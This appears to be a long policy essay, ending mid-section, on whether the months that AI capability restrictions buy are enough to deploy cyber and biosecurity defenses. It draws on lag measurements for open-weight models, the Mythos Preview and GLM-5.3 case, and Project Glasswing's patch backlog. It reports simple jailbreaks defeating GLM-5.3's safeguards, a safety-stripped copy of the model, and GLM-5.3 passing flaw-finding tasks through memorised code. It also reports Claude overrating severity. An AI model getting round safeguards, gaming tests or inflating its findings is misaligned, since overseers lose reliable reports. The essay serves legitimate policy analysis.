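# Can defenses be deployed in the time that AI restrictions buy?

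## Delay from restrictions and time to deploy defenses

A handful of companies build frontier models, the most capable artificial intelligence models at any given time. Most of these models run only on servers that the developer controls, so the developer can refuse a request, close a customer's account or withdraw the model. The developer of an open-weight model gives up that control by publishing the model's weights, the numbers that training produced. Anyone can then download, run and modify the model, and the developer cannot recall the copies.

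Open-weight models lag the frontier by an estimated 3 to 12 months, according to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), so a capability that a company restricts today is likely to reach the public fairly soon. This is welcome for most capabilities, but a few call for preparation, such as breaking into a power grid's control systems or helping a novice make a dangerous pathogen. Many of the protections against such attacks take years to put in place. Whether they can be ready in time depends on how long the restrictions delay public access and how long the protections take to deploy.

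### Restricting a capability and adapting to it

Governments and companies can limit who gets to use a dangerous capability, or they can make society less vulnerable to it. In *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI*, Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) call measures that limit the capability or its spread "capability-modifying interventions". These include training a model to refuse harmful requests, filtering its inputs and outputs, and releasing it in stages or not at all. They use "adaptation" to mean changing the rest of society to reduce the expected harm, given which capabilities exist and who has them. Climate policy has the same division between cutting emissions and preparing for the warming that happens anyway.

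The more a society has adapted, the more capability it can tolerate in openly available models. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) defines its risk threshold accordingly, so the same model can fall below the threshold in a well-prepared society and above it in an unprepared one. Writers on AI policy disagree about how much to rely on restrictions, and AI as Normal Technology's recent *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* argues for putting resilience first. But however much weight restrictions deserve, any temporary one raises the question of what to do before it lapses.

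### Why restrictions expire

Restrictions on a given capability lapse mainly because the capability gets cheaper. Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, trace the fall in cost to two sources. Chips improve: the computation that a dollar buys on AI hardware doubled about every two years between 2006 and 2021. Algorithms improve too. Between 2012 and 2022 the computation needed to reach 93% accuracy on ImageNet, a standard image-recognition test, halved every nine months. If a developer invests i dollars, hardware converts the money into computation, f_h(i), and algorithms convert the computation into performance:

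p = f_a(f_h(i))

Both functions rise over time, so reaching a fixed performance p takes less and less investment. Together, the two trends imply that the required investment falls by a factor of about 160 over four years. The actual cost of training a classifier to 93% accuracy on ImageNet fell by a similar factor, from over $1,000 in 2017 to $5 in 2021.

Pilz and colleagues call this the access effect, since it lets more and more people reach a level of capability that only large investors could reach before. The same improvements also have a performance effect, because a large investor can now get a better model for the same budget. The leaders therefore stay ahead and usually discover new dangerous capabilities first. Pilz and colleagues call the time between this discovery and the capability's spread to malicious users a critical period, and they argue that the success of any protective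 measure depends on the length of this period.

Helen Toner bases an argument about strategy on this observation in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*. Toner, director of strategy at the Center for Security and Emerging Technology and a former OpenAI board member, was responding to Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang. They had proposed keeping catastrophically misusable models away from malicious actors by tracking advanced chips, securing model weights and building in safeguards. Toner agrees that AI may well make massively harmful attacks much easier, that enough people would attempt them, and that present protections would not reliably stop them. She disagrees only with the claim that preventing the spread of such models is the one way to manage the danger.

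Her reason is that policies can have two kinds of target. A frontier target is whatever AI is most advanced at the time. A fixed-capability target is a set level of ability, such as being able to help a novice hack the US power grid. Restrictions can work reasonably well against a frontier target, because the best model costs more to build each year and its training may require hundreds of thousands of leading chips, which are hard to hide. Against a fixed-capability target, the same restrictions become less effective every year. Export controls will not stop someone from stacking eight chips in a basement, and eventually eight chips may be enough. Misuse by terrorists is a fixed-capability problem, because a model that can help someone engineer smallpox is still dangerous after a better model comes out.

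Toner compares the situation with an imaginary history of nuclear weapons in which the amount of uranium needed for a bomb, and the enrichment it requires, kept dropping. At first, inspectors could have watched a few mines and enrichment plants. Later they would have had to inspect anyone with a large plot of land, since ordinary soil contains traces of uranium. Controls on AI would likewise become both more invasive and less effective over time.

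### The adaptation buffer

Toner instead proposes treating the gap between frontier models and widely available ones as an "adaptation buffer", a limited period in which people know what attackers will soon be able to do and can prepare for it. Her examples include training for infrastructure operators, plans for recovery after a major cyberattack, stockpiles of protective equipment, faster vaccine production and better disease monitoring. Many of these involve no AI. She offers them as sketches, since she is not an expert in cybersecurity or biosecurity.

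Toner gives two ways to widen the buffer. The first is targeted delay, in which developers keep new frontier models private for a time and equivalent open models arrive later. The second is earlier forecasting, so that preparation can start when tests show a capability is coming, before any model has it. In 2025, she thought forecasters had already reached that point for models that help novices create known pathogens, citing OpenAI's statement that its models were "on the cusp" of giving meaningful help.

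Her second method, forecasting, can widen the buffer only if the buffer starts with the forecast, before the frontier model exists, so the buffer must be longer than her short definition of it. It has two parts. Warning time runs from when people clearly foresee a capability to when it first appears in a restricted model. The delay window runs from then until anyone can have the capability without restriction. Forecasting lengthens warning time, and targeted delay lengthens the delay window. A developer that holds a model back may also slow its followers, who learn partly from released models. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* argues this about Chinese laboratories but acknowledges counterarguments.

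If defenders always have better models than attackers, they might be able to use each new frontier system to protect against the weaker ones. Pilz and colleagues take this possibility seriously for cybersecurity, where an advanced model could find flaws before a weaker one exploits them, but they warn that biotechnology may greatly favor the attacker. *Small models, big threats*, a 2026 paper on AI that needs little computing power, gives a reason: using AI to design and deploy a bioweapon may be much easier than using it to make a vaccine and distribute it to a population. Helen Toner accepts that superior models will help in some cases, but she adds in an interview on the podcast *The Cognitive Revolution* that getting finished tools to the people who run water plants and power grids matters more. She expects a "dangerous transition period" even if AI favors defenders in the end, because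 thousands of infrastructure operators with old software cannot act as soon after a model's release as a disaffected teenager can.

This is a strong point, and it weakens Toner's own proposal as well as her opponents'. She acknowledges that the buffer may be too short, that the necessary changes may be too hard, and that someone may discover a technique that suddenly makes models already in circulation much better at hacking. In that last case, the delay window for the new capability would be roughly zero. If several new threats arrive within a few years, alongside economic and geopolitical turmoil, she does not "particularly like our chances." She also limits the argument to misuse by people, and is much less hopeful that adaptation would work against AI systems that escape human control.

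### What adaptation consists of

Toner's list of measures is loosely organized. Bernardi and colleagues offer a way to order it, based on the chain of events through which AI causes harm. A developer creates a capability, the capability spreads, someone uses it dangerously, the use causes an initial harm, and further damage follows. Capability-modifying interventions act on the first two steps, and adaptation acts on the rest. Adaptation takes three forms.

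Avoidance makes the dangerous use harder or less attractive, defense aims to keep it from succeeding if it occurs, and remedy limits the damage if it succeeds. For a terrorist attack on critical infrastructure, Bernardi and colleagues suggest international agreements to prosecute the attackers (avoidance), AI tools that detect and patch security flaws (defense), and backup power for hospitals together with rehearsed plans for restarting the grid (remedy). Remedies have the advantage that they can be put in place without waiting for an exact forecast. A hospital's generator, for example, works whether the power failed because of an AI-assisted attack or a storm.

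Bernardi and colleagues describe adaptation as a cycle, and resilience as the capacity to keep that cycle going. Society identifies and forecasts risks, finds and evaluates possible responses, implements some of them, measures whether they work, and then returns to the risks that remain. Early information speeds up the cycle. As an example, they cite DARPA and ARPA-H, two US research agencies that invested in hardening infrastructure in anticipation of AI tools for finding software flaws. They also recommend a restriction, the staged release of frontier models, because it gives society more time to adapt.

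However, knowing the danger and the remedy is not enough. Governments and the public took decades to implement measures against smoking after its harms were widely understood. Bernardi and colleagues attribute such failures to a lack of shared understanding, capable institutions and international coordination. None of these is a gap in scientific knowledge, and a better AI model would not obviously fill any of them.

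### Comparing the two durations

Call the time from the decision to deploy a defense until it protects enough to reduce harm substantially its deployment time. Some of that work may already lie in the past when a clear forecast arrives, so the relevant quantity is what remains. A defense is ready in time if

remaining deployment time ≤ warning time + delay window

Suppose forecasters predict a capability 6 months before it appears in a restricted model, and an open-weight model matches it 5 months after that. Defenders then have a buffer of 11 months, so a defense that takes 36 months to roll out arrives 25 months late.

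Doubling the delay window to 10 months still leaves a shortfall of 20 months. To close the gap through restriction alone, developers would have to hold the capability back for 30 months, six times as long as in the example. Alternatively, the rollout would have to start 25 months before the forecast, based on vaguer evidence. The delay window starts at the forecast, but deployment can't start until a government decides to act, so four months of deliberation add four months to the shortfall.

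The inequality treats each duration as a single known number and all attackers as one group. Commey (2026), in *Who Does Withholding Delay?*, relaxes both simplifications in a mathematical model of release policy. A developer gives selected defenders early access and publishes the model at a later time τ. The defenders finish deploying their protection at a random time T_P, while sophisticated adversaries obtain a substitute, by theft, by copying or from a foreign developer, at a random time T_S. The head start has been of use only if

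T_P < min(T_S, τ)

The defenders must beat both the adversaries and the publication date. If both random times follow exponential distributions, with deployment rate μ and adversary rate λ, the probability that they do so is

μ/(μ + λ) × (1 − e^(−(μ + λ)τ))

Commey's baseline assumes that adversaries take about 1.05 years on average to find a substitute, a figure chosen for illustration. If the defense takes three years on average and publication comes after five months, the chance of deploying the defense in time is about 11%. Without publication, it would rise only to about 26%, because adversaries would usually find a substitute some other way first. Even these figures overstate the defense's chances, because an exponential distribution of deployment times allows some chance of finishing almost at once, which is not possible for a rollout with many successive steps.

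Restrictions delay some attackers more than others, holding back a casual criminal for longer than an intelligence service. Publishing a model also doesn't let everyone use it immediately. The Chinese company Moonshot published the weights of its Kimi K3 model in July 2026 and recommended at least 64 specialized chips to run it, so most people could download the model but not readily use it, as Commey observes. Defenders face a similar delay, because a model may generate a software patch in minutes, but the patch protects nobody until someone has tested, distributed and installed it.

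### The stages of deployment

Most physical or technical defenses have to pass through roughly seven stages:

1. Invention: someone devises a protection that works in principle.
2. Evidence of safety: trials show that it works in practice and does no unacceptable harm.
3. Standard: engineers or regulators agree on a specification, so that makers know what to build and buyers what to ask for.
4. Mandate or funding: a legislature requires the defense, or somebody agrees to pay for it.
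5. Manufacture: producers make enough of it.
6. Installation: workers fit it in buildings, machines or networks, or distribute it to people.
7. Upkeep: owners maintain, update and eventually replace it.

The durations of stages that must happen in sequence add up, but stages that can run at the same time take only as long as the slowest one. A government that pays for factories while trials are still under way can therefore save a lot of time, at the risk of wasting the money.

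Defenses also start at different points on the list. Two of Toner's examples for biosecurity are a universal flu vaccine and a stockpile of protective equipment. The vaccine still has to be invented and tested in trials. Masks already exist, as do the standards and factories for making them, so a stockpile mainly needs money, production and storage, and later someone to replace the masks as they age. The same 11 months might be enough for much of the stockpile but far too little for the vaccine.

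A defense that is only partly deployed when a restriction lapses can still do some good. Coverage, the share of systems, buildings or people that a defense protects, usually grows gradually, and a hospital with backup power is safer even if other hospitals don't have it. In the example above, a rollout that proceeded evenly over 36 months would have reached about 31% of its intended coverage when the restriction lapsed. If standards and funding had taken up the first two years, it would have reached none. Partial coverage is worth less where attackers can choose their targets, since they can look for unprotected ones.

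## How long restrictions on AI capabilities have held

Evaluators have measured the delay window repeatedly. They usually take a newly released open-weight model, find the earliest closed model (one whose weights the developer keeps private) that did equally well on the same tests, and count the months between the two releases. Estimates for 2026 range from about two months to about ten. Part of that spread reflects real differences between models, but a surprising amount comes from the choice of test, since estimates for a single model vary with the test used.

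### Dating GLM-5.2

On June 16, 2026, the Beijing company Z.ai, also known as Zhipu AI, released GLM-5.2, probably the most capable open-weight model at the time. In *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) uses two kinds of test to compare GLM-5.2's hacking skills with those of earlier closed models.

One was a set of 70 short tasks, each testing a particular skill such as finding a flaw in a program, with five attempts per task. At every level of difficulty from novice to expert, GLM-5.2 did about as well as two US models that had come out four months earlier, OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6.

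The other was a simulated attack on a corporate network of about 20 machines. The attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. Over ten runs, GLM-5.2 got about as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. AISI treats this result as weaker evidence because it has fewer simulated networks than short tasks. It also can't tell whether a model that stalls lacks the skill for one step or has lost track of a long plan.

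AISI also tested V4-Pro, an open model from the Chinese company DeepSeek. The model trailed the frontier by five months on the short tasks. On the network attack, it did worse than a closed model that was seven months older and had not been at the frontier when it was released. AISI estimates the overall gap at 4 to 7 months. Its internal tests of open models from January to September 2025 had found a gap of 6 to 10 months.

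These figures have limits. The simulated network has no defenders who might notice the intruder. AISI made no special effort to get the best out of the open models, so the true gap may be slightly smaller. More importantly, the open models had matched only closed models released before April 2026, when Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 made some of the largest jumps in hacking ability that AISI had seen. AISI therefore could not say whether open models would repeat those jumps as quickly as they had matched the earlier models.

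*Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), from the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), uses a broader set of tests. CAISI combines the results with item response theory, a statistical method that rates models on a common scale according to which tasks they solve. Every 400 points of lead on this scale multiplies a model's odds of solving a task by ten. In hacking, GLM-5.2 matched Opus 4.6, which agrees with the four-month gap AISI found. In overall capability, it matched only OpenAI's GPT-5.2, from December 2025, a gap of six months.

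Two less formal estimates of the lag fall on either side of CAISI's. In *How far behind is open-source AI?*, the programmer yaroslavvb (2026) used the general index of the ratings company Artificial Analysis and found that GLM-5.2 matched a model from 3.4 months earlier. Nathan Lambert, who writes about open models, had predicted that their use would boom once one matched Opus 4.5 as a coding assistant. In Interconnects' *GLM-5.2 is the step change for open agents*, he judged that GLM-5.2 had reached that level, almost seven months after Opus 4.5 came out.

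| What the evaluator compared | Closed model that GLM-5.2 matched | Lag in months |
|---|---|---|
| General index (yaroslavvb) | GPT-5.4 | 3.4 |
| Short hacking tasks (AISI) | Opus 4.6, GPT-5.3-Codex | 4 |
| Combined hacking benchmarks (CAISI) | Opus 4.6 | 4 |
| Combined benchmarks in all fields (CAISI) | GPT-5.2 | 6 |
| Simulated network attack (AISI) | Opus 4.5 | just under 7 |
| Usefulness as a coding assistant (Interconnects) | Opus 4.5 | just under 7 |

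### Public tests and private ones

CAISI's scores suggest one reason for the disagreement. On a public set of high-school math competition problems, GLM-5.2 scored 98.6% and Claude Opus 4.8, a newer closed model, scored 97.1%. On PortBench, a private test in which models rewrite a program in another language, GLM-5.2 scored 41.7% and Opus 4.8 scored 60.7%. Z.ai had claimed that GLM-5.2 ranked between Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8 in coding, but CAISI found it significantly weaker on PortBench than the older Opus 4.6.

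The mathematics test is too easy to separate the best models, so even a large difference in ability would hardly show. The questions and answers of public tests can also end up in training data. The security company Irregular saw a form of this when it hid flaws in open-source code and asked GLM-5.3, Z.ai's next model, to find them. According to Help Net Security's *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (2026), code that the model recalled contributed to roughly 80% of the successful runs that Irregular examined. Irregular has seen the same behavior in closed models, so this result doesn't show that open models benefit more from such recall.

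Across 17 benchmarks in 2026, open models trailed closed ones by roughly 8 to 10 months where the questions were private and by only 4 to 6 months where they were public. Some of that difference may come from how the open models were run. Testers who want to keep their questions secret often use outside hosting companies, whose copies of the models sometimes perform slightly worse. Still, the private figure deserves some weight because an attacker's target is unlikely to resemble a published test question.

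Most other estimates fall between four and six months. In *Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months*, Edwards and Emberson (2026) used an index that the research organization Epoch AI compiles from many benchmarks. They found that open models have lagged the best closed models by an average of four months since January 2026. The difference in score was 8 points, about the same as between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. Lyptus Research estimated a lag of 5.7 months for hacking alone, according to The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*. Lyptus measured how long security experts would need for the tasks that a model completes half the time, a method that the research organization METR developed.

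Mozilla, the nonprofit behind the Firefox browser, fitted a curve to METR's data on such task lengths and estimated that open models trail closed ones by 4.4 months. Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind frontier US* notes that Mozilla advocates for open models. In Mozilla's fit, the length of task that open models can handle doubles every 3.9 months, against 5.5 months for closed ones. These rates are better read as a description of a short period. If both continued, open models would overtake closed ones in roughly a year, which is hard to believe if developers of open models learn partly from the leaders.

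Evidence is mixed on whether the gap is shrinking in general. AISI found that it narrowed for hacking between 2025 and 2026, but on Epoch AI's index it widened slightly, from an earlier average of three months to four.

### Lag at release and lag today

The lag between open and closed models also depends on the day it is measured. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) compares the date each major open model's weights became public with the date a closed model scoring at least as high on a general index first became publicly available. Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro came out on November 4, 2026, 64 days after Claude Fable 5.1, which had the same score. By December 3 no better open model had appeared, so the best open model was 93 days behind, although neither model had changed.

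The first number is the lag at release and the second is the current lag. The current lag grows by a day each day until a better open model comes out, so its average over a period tends to exceed the lags at release. Lags at release vary a lot from model to model. Raschka counts 71 days for Meta's Llama 3.1 405B in 2024, 130 for DeepSeek-R1, 95 for Kimi K3 and 175 for Amazon's Ergo, which came out on December 1, 2026.

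The lag at release is the right kind of measure for planning a defense, because it shows how long a given level of ability took to become public. But a new open model can make several levels public at once, and the lag at release measures only the shortest of their delays. Suppose closed models reach level 50 in January and level 60 in April, and the best open model then jumps from level 45 to level 60 in July. The lag at release is three months. This is correct for an attack that requires level 60, but an attack that requires level 50 had been out of public reach for six months. The comparison across 17 benchmarks also counts these lower levels, which may be another reason it gives longer gaps than Raschka's.

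Raschka also acknowledges that companies may have reached the same scores earlier with models they kept private. This matters a great deal for the most dangerous capabilities, because a developer may show a model to selected defenders months before selling anything like it to the public, and Raschka's count excludes those months.

### From Claude Mythos Preview to GLM-5.3

For one restriction on AI hacking capabilities, both the start and the end can be dated. In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, which it describes as the first AI model able to build sophisticated exploits (working attacks on software flaws) on its own from start to finish. Instead of releasing the model publicly, Anthropic gave access only to trusted defenders, through a program called Project Glasswing.

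On August 14, Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 but withheld the weights because the model had become better at hacking than the company had planned. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* reports that Z.ai wanted two weeks to test and strengthen its safeguards, and that selected security partners got access in the meantime. The weights appeared on the model-sharing site Hugging Face on August 28, according to KIberblick's *GLM-5.3* (2026). If GLM-5.3 matches Mythos Preview, the restriction on that level of ability lasted four to five months, about a tenth of which was Z.ai's own delay.

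GLM-5.3 seems close to Mythos Preview at building exploits. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026), in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, write for Anthropic that models with capabilities like those of Mythos Preview "have now arrived". Kumari (2026), in *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus*, reports Anthropic's test results. On ExploitBench, a set of known flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine, GLM-5.3 produced complete exploits in 50 of 410 attempts and Mythos Preview in 56. On a second, internal test, GLM-5.3 succeeded in 4% of tasks, while GLM-5.2 and Opus 4.6 succeeded in none.

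Anthropic has an interest in this result because it sells closed models, and a dangerous open competitor supports its case for caution. But a company seldom gains by announcing that a rival has caught up with it. Z.ai's figures also support the result. Z.ai reported 54.4% for GLM-5.3 on ExploitBench's graded score, which gives credit for partial progress, compared with the 57.2% that CAISI had measured for Mythos Preview. The two setups differ a little, since Z.ai reported 24.4% for the older GLM-5.2 and CAISI measured 21.4%.

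CAISI later estimated that GLM-5.3 was around four months behind the leading US systems, according to The Straits Times' *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say*. This estimate also fits the dates, since late April was four months before the weights were released.

Test results suggest that restrictions may buy more time against whole attacks, in which a model has to get from a first foothold through a network to its target, than against the building of exploits. Irregular built 13 such attack scenarios from real incidents, and GLM-5.3 completed three of them at least once. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra completed nine of ten in a separate assessment, though the tests were not identical. Irregular had seen a progression similar to GLM-5.3's in closed models, beginning with GPT-5.2, eight months before GLM-5.3. That similarity does not establish that GLM-5.3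 was only as good as GPT-5.2.

Lambert had written in Interconnects, "I don't expect an open-weights Mythos this year". Anthropic restricted Mythos Preview because of its ability to build exploits. If "a Mythos" means a model that can do this about as well, his prediction failed in August. Lambert follows open models closely, and his mistake shows that the average lag is a poor guide to when they will gain a particular ability. Only a month earlier, UK AISI / CAISI (2026) had tested Moonshot's Kimi K3 on ExploitBench. K3 did not gain full control of its target in any of the 41 tasks, whereas the best closed models did so in 20 on average. K3 did complete AISI's simulated network attack in one of ten attempts, so open models were more advanced in some skills than in others.

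By August Anthropic had a stronger restricted model, Mythos 5, which complicates dating the end of the restriction. Z.ai's own figures, reported in The Standard's *China's Z.ai says new model nears Anthropic's Mythos 5 in cyber-defence tests*, put GLM-5.3 slightly ahead of Mythos 5 at finding flaws but well behind at exploiting them, with 54.4% against 78.0% on ExploitBench. GLM-5.3 ended the restriction on a fixed level of ability but did not catch up with the frontier.

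The other complication is GPT-5.5, which also dates from April. In Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), skeptics point out that it equals Mythos Preview on a range of hacking benchmarks. OpenAI made GPT-5.5 publicly available with safeguards against misuse, so within weeks paying customers could use a model of similar strength if their requests got past the safeguards. A comparable model that anyone could run without safeguards was not available until August.

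### How capabilities leak

The simplest way for a restriction to fail is for another developer to reach the same ability and publish the weights, as happened with GLM-5.3. Safeguards trained into the model offer little protection after that. In tests by Fasano and colleagues, simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time. Anthropic's researchers also made an altered copy of the model that refused less and kept most of its normal abilities. The same simple techniques failed against Anthropic's safeguarded models, though the company was testing its own product. When someone does defeat a closed model's safeguards, the restriction does not delay that person at all, at least until the developer notices and closes the account.

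Distillation, which means training one model on another's outputs, may make the first kind of leak faster because it lets a follower gain part of the leader's ability without repeating all of the leader's work. Researchers at the security company Graphistry suggested that Z.ai had illegally distilled GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 to make GLM-5.2, according to Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026). In September the US agencies NSA, CISA and FBI alleged that Moonshot had used data from Claude Fable 5 to train Kimi K3. Mozilla's report describes this claim as "asserted, and unshown". If the allegations are right, restricting a model to a few vetted users protects against distillation as well as misuse.

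Theft would be quicker still. A thief who copied a restricted model's weights would have the capability at once, and so would everyone else if the thief published the weights.

### What lengthens the window

Hardware requirements considerably lengthen the wait for people who run models at home. Even GLM-5.3, which needs about a seventh as much memory as Kimi K3, requires at least 217 gigabytes, far more than an ordinary computer has. Tom's Hardware points out that Mozilla's figure of 4.4 months applies to models on hosted servers. On the index Mozilla used, the best open model that fits on a single server scores 10 points below the top, and the best one for a single graphics chip scores 23 points below.

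The hardware needed to run an open model holds back hobbyists for a while, but it is a minor obstacle for a criminal group with a budget, because an attacker can rent the hardware or pay a company that hosts the model. Anthropic gave GLM-5.3-Flash, a smaller version of GLM-5.3, public information about two known flaws, and it produced a working exploit with 20 minutes of human attention and $20.40 of computing. Open models can also be cheaper than the closed models they match. AISI estimates that one long run on its simulated network cost $46 with GLM-5.2 and about $85 with Opus 4.5 or 4.6.

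A developer can also hold back a finished model, as Z.ai did for two weeks. An expert on Chinese AI governance told The Standard that, to his knowledge, no Chinese laboratory had publicly justified a delay on safety grounds before. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* contrasts this delay with the restrictions at OpenAI and Anthropic, which require organizations to register for their strongest hacking models and have set no end date for the requirement. A delay by one open developer gives defenders at most that much extra time, and none if a competitor publishes an equally capable model in the meantime.

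Governments have so far done more about closed models than open ones. The White House introduced a voluntary framework in 2026 for reviewing certain closed frontier models for hacking risk, but The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that the framework did not cover open models. In August the Trump administration appeared to be considering ways to regulate open models too, according to Axios. US export controls on chips should slow Chinese developers, who make most of the leading open models. The size of that delay can't be worked out from the measured lags, because they already include it and nobody has observed the gap without the controls.

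### Biology

Almost all of this evidence concerns hacking or general ability, and AISI warns against drawing inferences about other capabilities from its results. No comparable measurement exists for biology. In CAISI's assessment, GLM-5.2 answered more sensitive biological questions than the US models did, and in more detail. However, CAISI graded only whether the model complied and how much relevant detail it gave, not whether its answers were accurate. The result therefore shows that GLM-5.2 had weaker safeguards, but not how far behind its knowledge of biology was.

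On a set of graduate-level science questions, GLM-5.2 scored 91.4%, about the same as Opus 4.8 at 90.9%. This suggests that the window for textbook knowledge is short, perhaps negligible. But a novice who wanted to make a pathogen would also need practical help when an experiment went wrong, and multiple-choice questions barely test a model's ability to provide it. To measure the biology window properly, an evaluator would have to run the same test of practical help on successive closed and open models. Until someone does, the figures for general ability are the best available substitute, with a much larger margin of error.

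### A short, a central and a long window

The evidence supports three values for the delay window.

- **Short: 2 months.** Kimi K3.1 Pro matched a closed model after 64 days on a general index, and a capability that depends mostly on general ability could spread as fast.
- **Central: 5 months.** This lies within AISI's range of 4 to 7 months for hacking and between Epoch's four months and Lyptus's 5.7. It is also close to the time between Mythos Preview and the release of GLM-5.3's weights.
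- **Long: 10 months.** AISI's upper figure for 2025 and the upper figure for private benchmarks in 2026 both reach this length. It is a reasonable assumption for long, complicated attacks, or for a period in which open developers also hold their models back.

Theft or a defeated safeguard could make the window shorter than two months for some attackers.

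## Finding and fixing software flaws with AI

AI probably speeds up software repair more than any other defense, because so much of the work is reading and writing code. Protecting users from a flaw takes five steps: someone discovers it, someone checks whether it is real and how serious it is (triage), a programmer writes and tests a fix, the software's maker releases the fix, and users install it. For a single flaw, these steps can take a few weeks, well within a five-month delay window. But AI now finds flaws by the thousand and has done much less for the later steps. It also helps attackers, who can study a fix before everyone has installed it.

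### Discovery

Firefox is a good example of how fast discovery has become. Early in 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 found 22 flaws in the browser in two weeks, as Ben Asher, Lucas and colleagues (2026) report in *Partnering with Mozilla to improve Firefox's security*. Mozilla rated 14 of them as high severity, equal to almost a fifth of the high-severity flaws it fixed in all of 2025. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in Firefox 150 while testing Claude Mythos Preview, over ten times more than it had found in Firefox 148 with Opus 4.6.

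Microsoft's monthly updates have grown just as sharply. They averaged around 100 security fixes in 2025. The October 2026 update had more than 1,400 and the November update nearly 1,100, which brought the year's total above 5,100, according to Hackaday's *This Week In Security* (2026). Microsoft attributes the volume to AI.

It is less clear how much of this rise comes from better models. Epoch AI found that the serious flaws reported by 21 large organizations exceeded the 2025 baseline by 142% in April 2026 and by 262% in May. But Anthropic had just offered its partners up to $100 million in credits for running its models, so part of the rise may reflect more spending on the search. Earlier models might have found many of the same flaws if someone had paid to run them as widely. The startup AISLE claims that some small open models can recognize several of the flaws Anthropic used to showcase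 Mythos Preview, although recognizing a flaw may be easier than finding it in a large program.

The case of curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, also suggests that the newest model was not essential for finding flaws. Curl's maintainers had already run several AI scanners on the code before Mythos Preview examined it, and the new model found only one more vulnerability, of low severity. Epoch AI concludes that Mythos Preview was a clear advance in building exploits, but that its advantage in finding vulnerabilities may be mainly that it raises fewer false alarms and judges severity better. If that is right, defenders could have started much of the search before April with models already on sale.

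### Project Glasswing

On April 7, 2026, Anthropic launched Project Glasswing, a managed access program that limits Mythos Preview to vetted users. Cloud Security Alliance (2026) counts twelve major technology partners in April. By late May the program had about 50 partners, and Anthropic later added about 150 organizations in more than 15 countries.

The partners searched their own software and within a month had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity, the top two grades. Cloudflare, which carries a large share of internet traffic, found 2,000 flaws, 400 of them high or critical. Several partners told Anthropic that they were finding flaws more than ten times as fast as before.

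Anthropic itself searched open-source software, which anyone can read and reuse and which volunteers often maintain. By May 22, Mythos Preview had flagged 23,019 possible flaws in over 1,000 projects and rated 6,202 of them as high or critical severity. Before Anthropic tells a project's maintainers about a flaw, one of six outside security firms usually reproduces it, reassesses its severity and writes a report. Of the first 1,752 findings rated high or critical that reviewers assessed, 90.6% were real flaws and 62.4% were confirmed as high or critical.

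Repairs went much more slowly. Anthropic had reported an estimated 530 serious flaws by then, and maintainers had patched 75. Anthropic gave three reasons for the low count. Maintainers conventionally have 90 days to fix a flaw before the finder publishes it, and most of that time remained. Some maintainers fix flaws without announcing it, so Anthropic was probably missing some patches. And the volunteers had too much to do.

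The first reason no longer applies to the early reports, whose 90 days ended in August. The table compares two sets of counts for flaws of all severities. Coopersmith (2026) quoted the first set in *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* in May, and Anthropic (2026) published the second in November. The May figure for possible flaws comes instead from the Glasswing update.

| Date | Possible flaws | Reported to maintainers | Patches Anthropic knew of | Patches as a share of reports |
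|---|---|---|---|---|
| May 22, 2026 | 23,019 | 1,596 | 97 | 6% |
| November 2, 2026 | 37,966 | 5,087 | 629 | 12% |

Over these 164 days, maintainers patched a little more than three flaws a day, while Anthropic reported about 21 a day. At that rate, maintainers would need almost four years to work through the remaining 4,458 reports, even if Anthropic sent no more. The real backlog is smaller, because some reports are mistaken or repeat earlier ones. But most of the possible flaws had not yet reached a maintainer, and the outside firms had reviewed only 6,376 of them, about 17%.

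Critics think the official numbers are too favorable. Security expert Bruce Schneier wrote in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update* that something about the data seemed "fishy" and that Anthropic was asking the public to trust it without details. Patrick Garrity of the security company VulnCheck counted the entries marked as fixed in Anthropic's ledger of individual findings. In September he found 202, while Anthropic's dashboard showed 421 patches (Garrity, 2026, *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*). *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026) reports that by November he counted 217, while the dashboard showed 629. Anthropic had not responded to Poireault's questions when the article appeared. Whichever count is right, maintainers had patched at most about an eighth of the flaws Anthropic had reported to them.

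Garrity also found that 2,073 of the ledger's 7,349 entries, or 28%, were duplicates or findings that Anthropic had withdrawn. He asked how this fits with Anthropic's claim that 94.2% of reviewed findings are valid. Part of the answer is that Anthropic counts a finding as valid if the flaw exists, even if someone else had already reported it or the maintainer sees no need to fix it. So the 94.2% shows that the model seldom invents flaws, but it is weak evidence of how many reports are worth a maintainer's time. Claude also tends to overrate severity. Among findings that both had rated, Claude put 91.5% in the top two grades and the maintainers put 51.3% there.

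Daniel Stenberg, who maintains curl, received 45 reports through Glasswing in the autumn. He had analyzed 34 of them by November 6 and found that 19 were not vulnerabilities. He had confirmed six, all of low severity.

### From a report to an installed fix

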